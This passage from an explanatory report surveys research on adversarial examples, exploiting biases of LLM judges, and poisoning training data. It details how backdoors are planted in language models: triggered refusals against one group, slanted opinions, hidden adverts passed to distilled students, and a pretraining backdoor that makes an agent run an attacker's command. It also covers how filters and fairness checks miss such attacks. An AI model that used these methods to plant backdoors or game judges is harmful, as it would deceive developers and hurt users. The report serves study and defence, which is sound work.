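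If the alterations had only exploited glitches in the first model, the second would have had nothing to learn from them. A trace of the visible content might have leaked into the new labels, so a second version of the experiment gave every class a fixed wrong label, for example labelling all the dogs as ships. Anything a model learned from the visible dog would then hurt it in the test, but it still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

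Models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, which helps explain why an image that fools one model often fools others. An attacker who cannot see inside a company's classifier can therefore build a substitute, find images that fool it, and use those images against the company's classifier.

### Bugs and crowded representations

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that adversarial examples could have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) looked for those causes. They trained the same model four more times from different random starting points and checked whether an image that fooled the original also changed the new models' answers. If it did, the attack had probably altered a feature of the data. Otherwise, the attack had exploited what the researchers call a bug, a blind spot in one particular set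 of parameters.

Many of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered features. Bugs were also easy to disrupt. When the researchers deliberately made attacks that would not transfer to the copies, small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original answer about 86% of the time. Ordinary attacks still worked about 95% of the time after the same changes.

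Crawford and colleagues also cast doubt on another of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues had built a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, such a model got 2.0% right under a standard attack, compared with 61.6% for a model trained specifically to resist attacks, which showed that the dataset still contained fragile features.

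Another explanation is that a network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, a common image model, sorts images into 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. When three concepts share two dimensions, the best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, and increasing one by 1 reduces each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can combine many such side effects.

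Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from this geometry. The attacks found by a standard search closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where random changes score 0. As the geometry of different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause the weakness, but that the weakness can also arise without it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause.

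The last two explanations need not be rivals. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack in and so less interference. I would be wrong to treat the matter as closed on that basis, but the

 difference between features and bugs matters in practice. An attack on a shared feature can work on a model that the attacker has never seen, while finding a bug usually takes close access to the model itself.

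### How robust image models are in 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and correct it on the altered images. This helps, but many attacks still succeed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 93.6% of normal photos right, but only 75.28% when an attack could change each pixel by about 3% of the brightness range. The best ordinary model got 99.5% of normal photos right. Robust models were less accurate on normal photos than ordinary models of the same or similar design, with an average gap of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points across the four benchmarks.

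Photos are harder to classify under attack when they are larger and there are more classes to choose from. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading robust models for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, classified between 42% and 62% of the photos correctly under attacks half as strong.

Reznik and colleagues also tested whether these models classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time. The two models' average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of them. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in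 making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models resist tiny changes to an image but still don't classify images as people do, which leaves room for attacks that use larger changes.

### Writing for a model that judges

Language models now grade other models' answers, screen job applicants and recommend products. Anyone who writes text for such a model to judge can try to appeal to its known preferences.

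One bias that can be exploited is a model's preference for options in a particular position. In the data from Laurito and colleagues' study of machine-written descriptions, Żatuchin found that GPT-3.5 picked the second text about nine times in ten when judging GPT-4's film summaries. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92% of the time when judging product descriptions by another model, Mixtral. If Llama were choosing between products, a seller could buy the first position to get a weaker product chosen.

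Showing each pair in both orders, or randomising the order, stops any one seller from benefiting from its position but can hide other preferences. Llama chose its own product descriptions over human ones in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the items where it gave the same answer in both orders. An auditor should therefore count verdicts that change with the order separately from those that do not.

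Writers rarely control the order in which a judge sees the answers, but they can pad their own. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested models that judge answers about images as well as text, found that padding swayed them even more than order did, and some strongly favoured the wordier answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews studies in which model judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers, or responded to formatting and signs of authority.

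A preference for machine-written prose may be the easiest bias to exploit, because anyone with a chatbot can produce such prose. A seller does not need to know which model the buyer uses. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. It is less obvious which model a job applicant should use to write a résumé. Xu and colleagues found that, before any adjustment for quality, GPT-4o was 39% more likely to choose DeepSeek-V3's version of a résumé than its own.

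Better writing does not explain all of this. Xu and colleagues had people compare the summaries at the top of the résumés, and the three models they checked still chose their own versions in cases where people thought the human one was clearer or more effective. The researchers' two corrections, the instruction to ignore a résumé's origin and the vote with two much smaller models, worked unevenly. The figures are the remaining bias towards the model's own version over the human one, in percent:

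| Model | No correction | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote appears to be clearly the best method, though part of its success may come from added randomness. If coin flips replaced the two small models' votes, they would cancel each other out half the time and overrule the large model a quarter of the time, which would cut the bias roughly in half. The actual reductions were larger. Even so, a lower bias score does not show whether the panel still picks the better applicants, which an employer would want to know.

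The cause of the preference is disputed, and the instruction's uneven results are consistent with more than one explanation. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment who had written what, so the preference may not come from recognising AI authorship. If models like a certain style, telling them to ignore the author should have little effect, as with DeepSeek-V3. Stated authorship can also matter. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's shifts the verdict. Such labels are easy to remove. Style is harder to remove, but Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own by a third to a half.

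Most of these numbers come from models that newer ones have replaced, so the effects may now be larger or smaller. The romance authors' private chats show that people look for such weaknesses without waiting for researchers to measure them. Sellers can also now write web pages for the models that search them.

### When changing the input is not cheating

In Hardt and colleagues' game, changing a person's features never changes what that person deserves. But a real applicant who pays off a debt to raise a credit score also becomes more likely to repay the next loan. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first study of learning in settings where people can truly improve.

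Whether people exploit a bias depends on which changes the model rewards. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) analyses rules that, like the lender's, add up weighted features. If the effort required is proportional to the size of the change, only people just below the passing score make changes, and they put all their effort into the feature that raises their score most per unit of effort. Suppose one unit of effort earns 20 points through paying off debt and 40 through opening accounts that the applicant never uses. Everyone who makes a change will open accounts. If the lender cuts the weight on accounts by more than half, the same people will pay off debt instead.

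That can reverse the bleak result about social burden. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that people may end up better off when the features they change really affect the outcome. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that, in its model, some linear rule classifies everyone correctly and gets everyone who can improve to qualify. The lender still has to find such a rule. Past loans show which features are correlated with repayment, but not which cause it, and a lender that guesses wrong will reward people for opening accounts even if that doesn't make them more likely to repay.

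Changing a submission can be fair even when the change doesn't improve it. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of a user whose harmless post was wrongly removed by an automated filter. Rewording the post makes it no more harmless, but it leads to the right decision. A good applicant who runs a résumé through the employer's preferred chatbot may also be correcting a mistake. But the user takes nothing from anyone else, whereas Xu and colleagues' simulated employers had only four interview slots for every ten résumés, so an applicant who won a slot because of a résumé's wording took it from another applicant.

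## How can someone plant a bias in the training data?

An applicant who rewrites a résumé to suit a model exploits a bias that the model already has. Douglas Yeung, a social psychologist at the US research institute RAND, argued in *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident* (Scientific American) that people could also introduce a bias deliberately through the training data. A company might release biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it and make their own products worse. A hate group might use a biased algorithm to exclude people, and a foreign government might use one to deepen divisions in a rival society.

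Many datasets are already biased, so an attacker could pick one without tampering with it, knowing what it would do to the model. If caught, they could call the bias an accident. Yeung thought this plausible deniability made such attacks so insidious, and that intent would be difficult to prove. The essay is an opinion piece and gives no case of anyone doing this. Researchers have since built working versions of several such attacks in the laboratory.

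### Two measures of unequal outcomes

To tell whether a planted bias has worked, researchers need to measure how differently a model treats two groups. Let S be 1 for people in the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Let Ŷ be the model's decision, with 1 for a loan approval, and let Y be the correct decision. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is the gap between the groups' approval rates:

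SPD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|

The equalized odds difference (EOD) compares only people who deserve the same decision. It takes the gap in approval rates among those who should get a loan, and the gap among those who should not, and keeps the larger:

EOD = max over y of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0)|

Suppose 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 would repay a loan, and a model approves exactly those people. The SPD is 0.10 but the EOD is 0. If the model then refuses a fifth of the good borrowers in group 0, both measures rise to 0.20. Both reach their maximum of 1 when the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

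### Tying approval to group membership

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, worked out how an attacker can push both measures towards 1 just by adding records. The mechanism is easiest to follow in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each fact about a person as a separate piece of evidence. For an applicant in group s with other features x₁ to xₖ, it computes one score for approval and one for refusal, and picks the higher:

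score(y) = P(Y = y) × P(S = s | Y = y) × P(X₁ = x₁ | Y = y) × … × P(Xₖ = xₖ | Y = y)

In the simplest version, the computer calculates every probability in the formula by counting training records, so new records change the probabilities directly.

For example, a lender might have 1,000 past decisions, 500 for each group, with 300 approvals in group 1 and 250 in group 0. Group 1 then makes up 300 of the 550 approvals (54.5%) and 200 of the 450 refusals (44.4%). Dividing the first share by the second shows that belonging to group 1 multiplies an applicant's odds of approval by about 1.23.

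An attacker adds 50 approved records for group 1 and 50 refused records for group 0. Group 1 now makes up 350 of the 600 approved records (58.3%) and 200 of the 500 refused ones (40%), so its factor rises to 1.46, while group 0's falls from 0.82 to 0.69. Before the attack, an applicant from group 0 whose other features favoured neither outcome had even odds, 250 approvals to 250 refusals. The odds are now 250 to 300, so the model refuses the applicant.

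Income and missed payments could still outweigh the group, so the attacker also has to make them less informative, for example by filling in the other features of the added records at random. As the attacker adds more of these records, incomes among approvals and refusals become more alike, and the factor for income approaches 1. Chan and Tong proved that if the attacker also balances the total numbers of approvals and refusals, enough added records will make a naive Bayes model approve all of group 1 and refuse all of group 0.

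The theorem holds only as the number of added records grows without bound, and its proof gives no figure for a dataset of a particular size. In the lender's case, once approvals and refusals are equal in number, the factor for group 1 is (300 + added approvals) ÷ 200. Adding 450 approvals and 550 refusals, so that half of all the records are fake, raises the factor only to 3.75. A long history of missed payments could still get an applicant from group 1 refused.

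Chan and Tong's practical attack makes better use of each record. It finds real people whom a trial model does not yet judge by group, and adds copies of their records with the label changed to match the group. They tested it on three standard datasets, with gender as the group and four kinds of model. COMPAS contains records of US criminal defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending. These are the results when the attack added as many records as the dataset already held:

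| Dataset | Real records | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Rise in EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 800 | 18.5 to 41.0 | 0.32 to 0.83 |
| Drug use | 1,500 | 20.5 to 40.5 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| COMPAS | 5,771 | 4.4 to 41.9 | 0.16 to 0.78 |

The EOD reached 1 in four of the twelve combinations of dataset and model. But these results don't fit Chan and Tong's description of the attack as adding a small fraction of records while preserving performance. Eleven of the twelve models lost at least 18 points of accuracy, which most lenders would notice. The other lost 4.4 points, and its EOD rose by only 0.16. On COMPAS, an older attack raised the EOD of logistic regression, a common type of model, by 0.67 and lowered its accuracy by 13 points, while the new attack raised the EOD by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points. The older attack might well go unnoticed for longer in practice. Chan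 and Tong's attack also did more damage than its rivals at most smaller budgets, which are more realistic.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker has to see the training data and add many records to it. An outsider could only add records by applying for loans, and the lender decides whether to record each application as approved. That leaves insiders, hackers and companies that sell credit data as possible attackers.

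### Refusals and insults aimed at one group

It is easier to plant a bias in language models, because their developers often use training data and model parts shared by others. Post-training normally includes some examples of harmful requests followed by a polite refusal. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, used examples of the same form to make models refuse harmless questions about a chosen group. They also included the same questions about other groups, with normal answers, so that the group was the only difference between the questions that were refused and those that were answered. The model can already refuse requests, so it only has to learn to do so in a new case. Al Mamun and colleagues think this is why the attack needs so little data and changes the parameters so little.

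One test used ChatDoctor, an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity. With 1% of its training data poisoned, it refused 23 of 100 medical questions from patients described as South Asian, and hardly any of the same questions from other patients. It did so even after further training on 10,000 ordinary medical conversations.

The other test was a hiring tool that summarised each CV and then scored the summary. The researchers trained it to refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates, and CVs without a proper summary scored badly. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the tool rejected 27% of 100 suitable Stanford candidates, compared with 2% when the same CVs named other universities. Al Mamun and colleagues report parity gaps of 23% and 27% for the two tests, although subtracting the 2% brings the second closer to 25 points. With only 100 cases in each test,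 either figure could easily be off by eight points.

In the main scenario, the attacker trains an adapter, a small file of parameter changes that customises a larger model, and uploads it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Anyone can do this, so the assumed access is realistic, but a developer still has to choose that adapter over others. The attacker picks all of the adapter's training data, so the poisoned share isn't limited to 1%.

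The share matters more in their other scenario, federated learning, in which several organisations train copies of a model on private data and a server averages their changes. When one participant in ten was malicious, the shared model refused about 59% of questions on the targeted topics. If a group of hospitals trained a model this way, one dishonest or hacked member would be enough to plant a bias.

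An attacker can also target people by the way they write. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, paired prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with hostile, stereotyped replies. They mixed these with ordinary training examples and fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. An automated classifier then scored how toxic the models' answers were to prompts in AAVE and to the same prompts in Standard American English (SAE):

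| Ordinary examples | Poisoned examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAVE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| about 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| about 4,000 | 40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| about 4,000 | 200 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

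The highest scores are all for AAVE, so the attack can clearly work, but the results are otherwise erratic. The 3B model was less toxic with 40 poisoned examples than with none, and in the larger dataset 50 examples affected it far more than 200 did. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the last row shows the opposite. It is also doubtful that an attacker could get the poisoned examples into the training data, because a curator who read the replies would see the insults. The effects may be harder to spot than the poisoned examples, because GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a second judge, found racial stereotypes even in answers with low toxicity scores.

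### Planted opinions

A model's builder has the best access to its training data. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assumed that the builder wants to sway the public and can poison from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 2, an open model from 2023, to give slanted answers about abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden. In some versions, a particular word in the prompt triggered the slanted answers. In others, the topic itself did, so anyone who asked about it would set off the backdoor without knowing.

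Another model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original Llama 2 scored 0.13. The strongest topic-triggered attack reached about 0.5 with 5% of the data poisoned and did no better at 100%, so the builder's extra control added little for that method. The poisoned model's score on a general knowledge test did not change. Planting a positive slant barely worked, and the lowest negativity score was 0.10. Das and colleagues suggest that the model was already positive about these topics and that very positive answers were harder for it to learn. The scale is probably also part of the reason, because it gives 0 to any answer without negativity and so can barely measure extra praise.

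Someone can plant a bias using training examples that don't look like propaganda. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions. The answers favoured free markets, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. The researchers checked that each answer was factually defensible, and OpenAI's moderation system let the dataset through. The fine-tuned model shifted to the right on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to the same questions shifted it to the left.

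They also wrote prompts meant to draw out extreme views, and had a model score the answers from 0 to 1. After the free-market training, the average score on the hard-right prompts rose from 0.09 to 0.28. It also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left prompts, so some of the change was probably a general loosening of restraint rather than a shift in ideology. Graham and colleagues were mainly concerned about developers causing this by accident, but they note that an adversary could do it deliberately. This comes closest to the deniable attack Yeung had in mind, since a supplier could defend every answer in the dataset. The supplier would need a developer willing to fine-tune on it, though the effect survived some dilution with generic data.

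Someone with no access to a developer could try leaving comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often these comments would end up in a language model's pretraining data. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall estimate of 0.13%. The true rate is probably lower, because the first figure counts every page with a comment section, and some sites require an account or delete spam.

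Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text that included a small proportion of planted comments favouring one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Post-training on clean data removed much of this preference, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger, and an opinion planted this early has to persist through everything the developer does afterwards.

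### From a teacher to its students

Developers often train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. If someone has planted a bias in the teacher, the student can learn it too. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), using adverts for "Gibble", a fictitious company. They added 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the total, to the training data of a teacher with 9 billion parameters. When summarising product reviews, the teacher promoted Gibble 69.4% of the time, and a student with 2 billion parameters did so 76.9% of the time. Neither model mentioned Gibble in other tasks.

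Chaudhari and colleagues call this amplification, but the results varied by 7 to 10 points across three training runs, so the difference may be chance. A second experiment, in which the researchers spread 50 poisoned examples over many tasks, gives much better evidence. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher inserted the advert 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. This is probably because the student saw far more adverts than the teacher had. Only one in 200 of the teacher's training examples contained an advert, but the teacher put adverts into about 69% of its answers on the tasks it was teaching.

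The attack assumes that some of the people who write training examples are corrupt. This is plausible because developers buy such examples from vendors, who may use thousands of remote contractors. One person could write all 25 examples. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that a contractor could deny wrongdoing by passing off a slightly biased answer as a creative choice. That excuse would be less convincing if someone compared all 25 answers and saw the same brand in each. The attacker also needs sample questions from the tasks that the student will learn, which are easy to get for common tasks such as summarising reviews but harder to get for a company's private tasks.

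*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the same researchers, tested a similar attack on 12 open models. The team added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones to make the models include a particular year, animal, place or name in a certain kind of writing. Eleven of the models did so more than 70% of the time under the most effective of 16 variants. The average across all variants and models was 38.8%, which is a fairer estimate of what an attacker who could not try every variant would achieve. Larger models were no safer. The attack worked less often in longer answers, with success falling from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000.

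A student model may pick up a bias from its teacher even when every visible trace of the bias has been removed from the teacher's outputs. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had teachers with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, write only sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers picked up the trait. Nature Asia notes that the study tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and that the mechanism is unclear.

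In those experiments, the trait did not pass between models that had started from different random parameters, which suggested that an attacker would need a student closely related to the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that it can pass between unrelated models, but much more weakly. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. Between two different model designs, 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. In one family of models, random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number still produced 40% to 92% of the effect.

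### What a comparison of groups would reveal

Chan and Tong say that their attack stays hidden only if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group. In the lender's example, the 100 added records widen the gap between the groups' approval rates in the training data from 10 percentage points to 18. A lender that tracked the gap from one training run to the next would see the jump. The medical chatbot's refusals would show up just as clearly if a tester asked it the same questions on behalf of different ethnic groups.

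However, the developer has to compare the right groups. A check on race and gender would miss the hiring tool's rejections, which depended on a university. It would also miss the dialect attack unless the testers wrote some prompts in AAVE. An advert for Gibble or a slant against a politician reaches all users equally, so the parity difference could be zero even if the attack worked perfectly. General ability tests are no substitute, because poisoning changed the models' scores on three standard benchmarks by an average of one percentage point in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

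Someone could plant a bias by deliberately choosing a dataset that is already biased. This would leave no sudden jump to notice, only a gap that looks like all the others. Yeung suggested that the motive may not matter, because any such bias needs fixing. The motive makes no difference to the applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses, but it matters to the lender, which may well buy its next dataset from the same supplier if it cannot tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

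## How much poisoned data does it take, and has it been done outside the laboratory?

A few dozen poisoned examples can bias a model during post-training, but the attacker needs access to a developer, a supplier or a contractor. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, so almost anyone can try to add to it, but the quantity needed is an obstacle. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% is more text than most attackers could write and place on the web.

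### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption in the largest pretraining experiments of this kind up to then. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio that gave the largest model 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

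The models learned from the poisoned documents to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers gave each model ordinary passages to continue, with and without the phrase, and measured the perplexity of the results, which is how hard each next token is to predict. In these tests, a rise of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while text written without it stayed coherent.

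The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. This is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. To poison 0.1% of the largest model's text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

### Why the count matters more than the share

A simplified model that only counts words shows how this can happen. Suppose a phrase appears in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time. The model would always predict gibberish after the phrase, whether the rest of the training set held a million documents or a billion, because none of the others contains the phrase. If the phrase also appeared in 10,000 normal documents, gibberish would follow it only 2.4% of the time, and doubling the normal text would roughly halve that figure.

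The lender's attacker had to outweigh the real data. Every real loan record lists the applicant's group, so each one counts for or against the false link between group and approval, and a bigger dataset requires more fake records. A backdoor with a rare trigger avoids this problem because few real records contain the trigger.

Counting poisoned documents simplifies what happens in training, because all documents adjust the same parameters. Clean text can therefore disturb a backdoor even if it never mentions the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for this by learning more from each example.

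They also tested the idea on a half-trained copy of an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but copies trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often. Packing many poisoned examples into a single training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

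When the researchers kept training these models on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened. This extra training lasted at least 1,700 steps, only a little over 1% of a full training run for this model. How fast the backdoor faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear pattern.

Gibberish is also a modest goal for an attacker. It could make a chatbot useless whenever someone mentions a certain name, but it gives the attacker no control over what the chatbot does. The 72 models were tested straight after pretraining, whereas a commercial model goes through post-training before anyone uses it.

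### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attempted a more dangerous attack. They tried to make an agent run a command on its user's computer that would let the attacker run any program there. The attacker in their experiment could only add documents to the pretraining text.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. This post-training had three stages: imitating good examples, learning from people's preferences between answers, and practising computer tasks that a program could check.

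They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that already appears on the target's own computers, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release. The figures are the percentage of about 1,000 test requests in which the finished agent produced the harmful command, averaged over three training runs:

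| Parameters | Ordinary text, one attempt | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9 | 51.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 50.9 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

The columns for 32 attempts count a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt produced the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because an agent with many users will meet the trigger many times, but it makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any one occasion. The results also varied widely between training runs. For the middle size, success with ordinary text ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

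With 32 attempts per request, the largest model obeyed the rare string at least once on only 10.5% of requests. The figure would have been roughly 40% if the model had the same small chance of obeying on every request. The successes must therefore have clustered on certain requests, and repeating the others would have gained the attacker little.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more than the size of the model. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent met the trigger and ran the command. Others were ordinary technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. With the ordinary-text trigger, the prose produced the 92.7% in the table, and the imitation conversations produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues think that clean post-training overwrites a habit of response but does not correct a false fact. If so, a filter that looks for suspicious conversations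 would miss the more effective prose documents.

A developer running the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Testing the model before post-training would not reliably have revealed the backdoor either. At that stage, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs. The backdoor mostly emerged after the model had learned the format in which agents receive requests.

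### Fitting a fixed count to a fixed share

The two experiments' results don't conflict, though one gives the dangerous amount of poison as 250 documents and the other as 0.1% of the training text. Hu and colleagues' main models were all trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so their experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text mattered.

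The count was certainly much larger. Their poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 0.1% of the text comes to about 500,000 documents. They also trained a few of the largest models on less poison, using the rare string. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% for the matching run at 0.1%.

Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Yet Souly and colleagues got gibberish reliably, while the other team got its command on only about 1.4% of requests. The most likely reasons are that an exact command is harder to plant than gibberish and that the agent went through post-training afterwards. The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends heavily on the behaviour, even if it depends little on the size of the training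 set. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so it is weak evidence of where the threshold lies.

Against a commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens, Hu and colleagues' attack would still work with 500,000 documents if it needs a fixed count, but would take 50 million if it needs a fixed share of the training data. Nobody has published an experiment on that scale that would show which it needs.

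Graf and colleagues' study of planted comments allows a rough check for a different kind of poison, a preference for one company over its rival. The training data for their 65-million-parameter model included about 260,000 poisoned tokens (0.01%), and the model's preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. The data for their 709-million-parameter model included about 280,000 (0.001%), and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The effect was about the same although the share was ten times smaller, which again suggests that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share. Going by the counting example, some dilution would be expected, since clean text mentions both companies. Perhaps there was little because clean text rarely compares them directly.

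The two 2026 studies had conflicting results on model size. Larger models kept the backdoor better through post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but lost more of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues'. The results on prose also conflict. Hu and colleagues found it the stronger form, but Graf and colleagues' planted comments, when written as prose without question-and-answer labels, had no measurable effect on their largest model after post-training.

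The attackers planted different things, which may explain some of this. Post-training includes plenty of balanced answers to ordinary questions, which could correct a preference between two companies, but nothing in it would contradict a rule about an obscure trigger. The amount of training may also have contributed. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so the smallest read about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, whereas Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at 40. It would be risky to assume from either study that the largest commercial models are especially vulnerable or especially safe.

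### How text gets into a training set

An attacker can easily write 250 poisoned documents, but a developer's software has to collect them and then keep them. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment left on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Allowing for error, Graf and colleagues estimated the number at between 100,000 and a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. At the 0.13% rate, 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million attempts, and the 500,000 in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take about 385 million.

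The first figure depends on treating a page with a short comment as equivalent to one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. The simulated comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments were also readable questions and answers, so the estimate doesn't show that gibberish would survive as often.

Most web pages have no comment section, so an attacker cannot plant comments on them. Among pages that have one, most losses occur during filtering. Simple rules, such as those on length, repetition and banned sites, removed about 71% of the pages with planted comments. Language checks removed about 60% of the remainder, and a program that scores writing quality removed about half of what was left. These filters judge whole pages, so a good article helps a poisoned comment beneath it get through. Pages with planted comments passed slightly less often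 than pages with natural ones, 5.5% compared with 7.2%.

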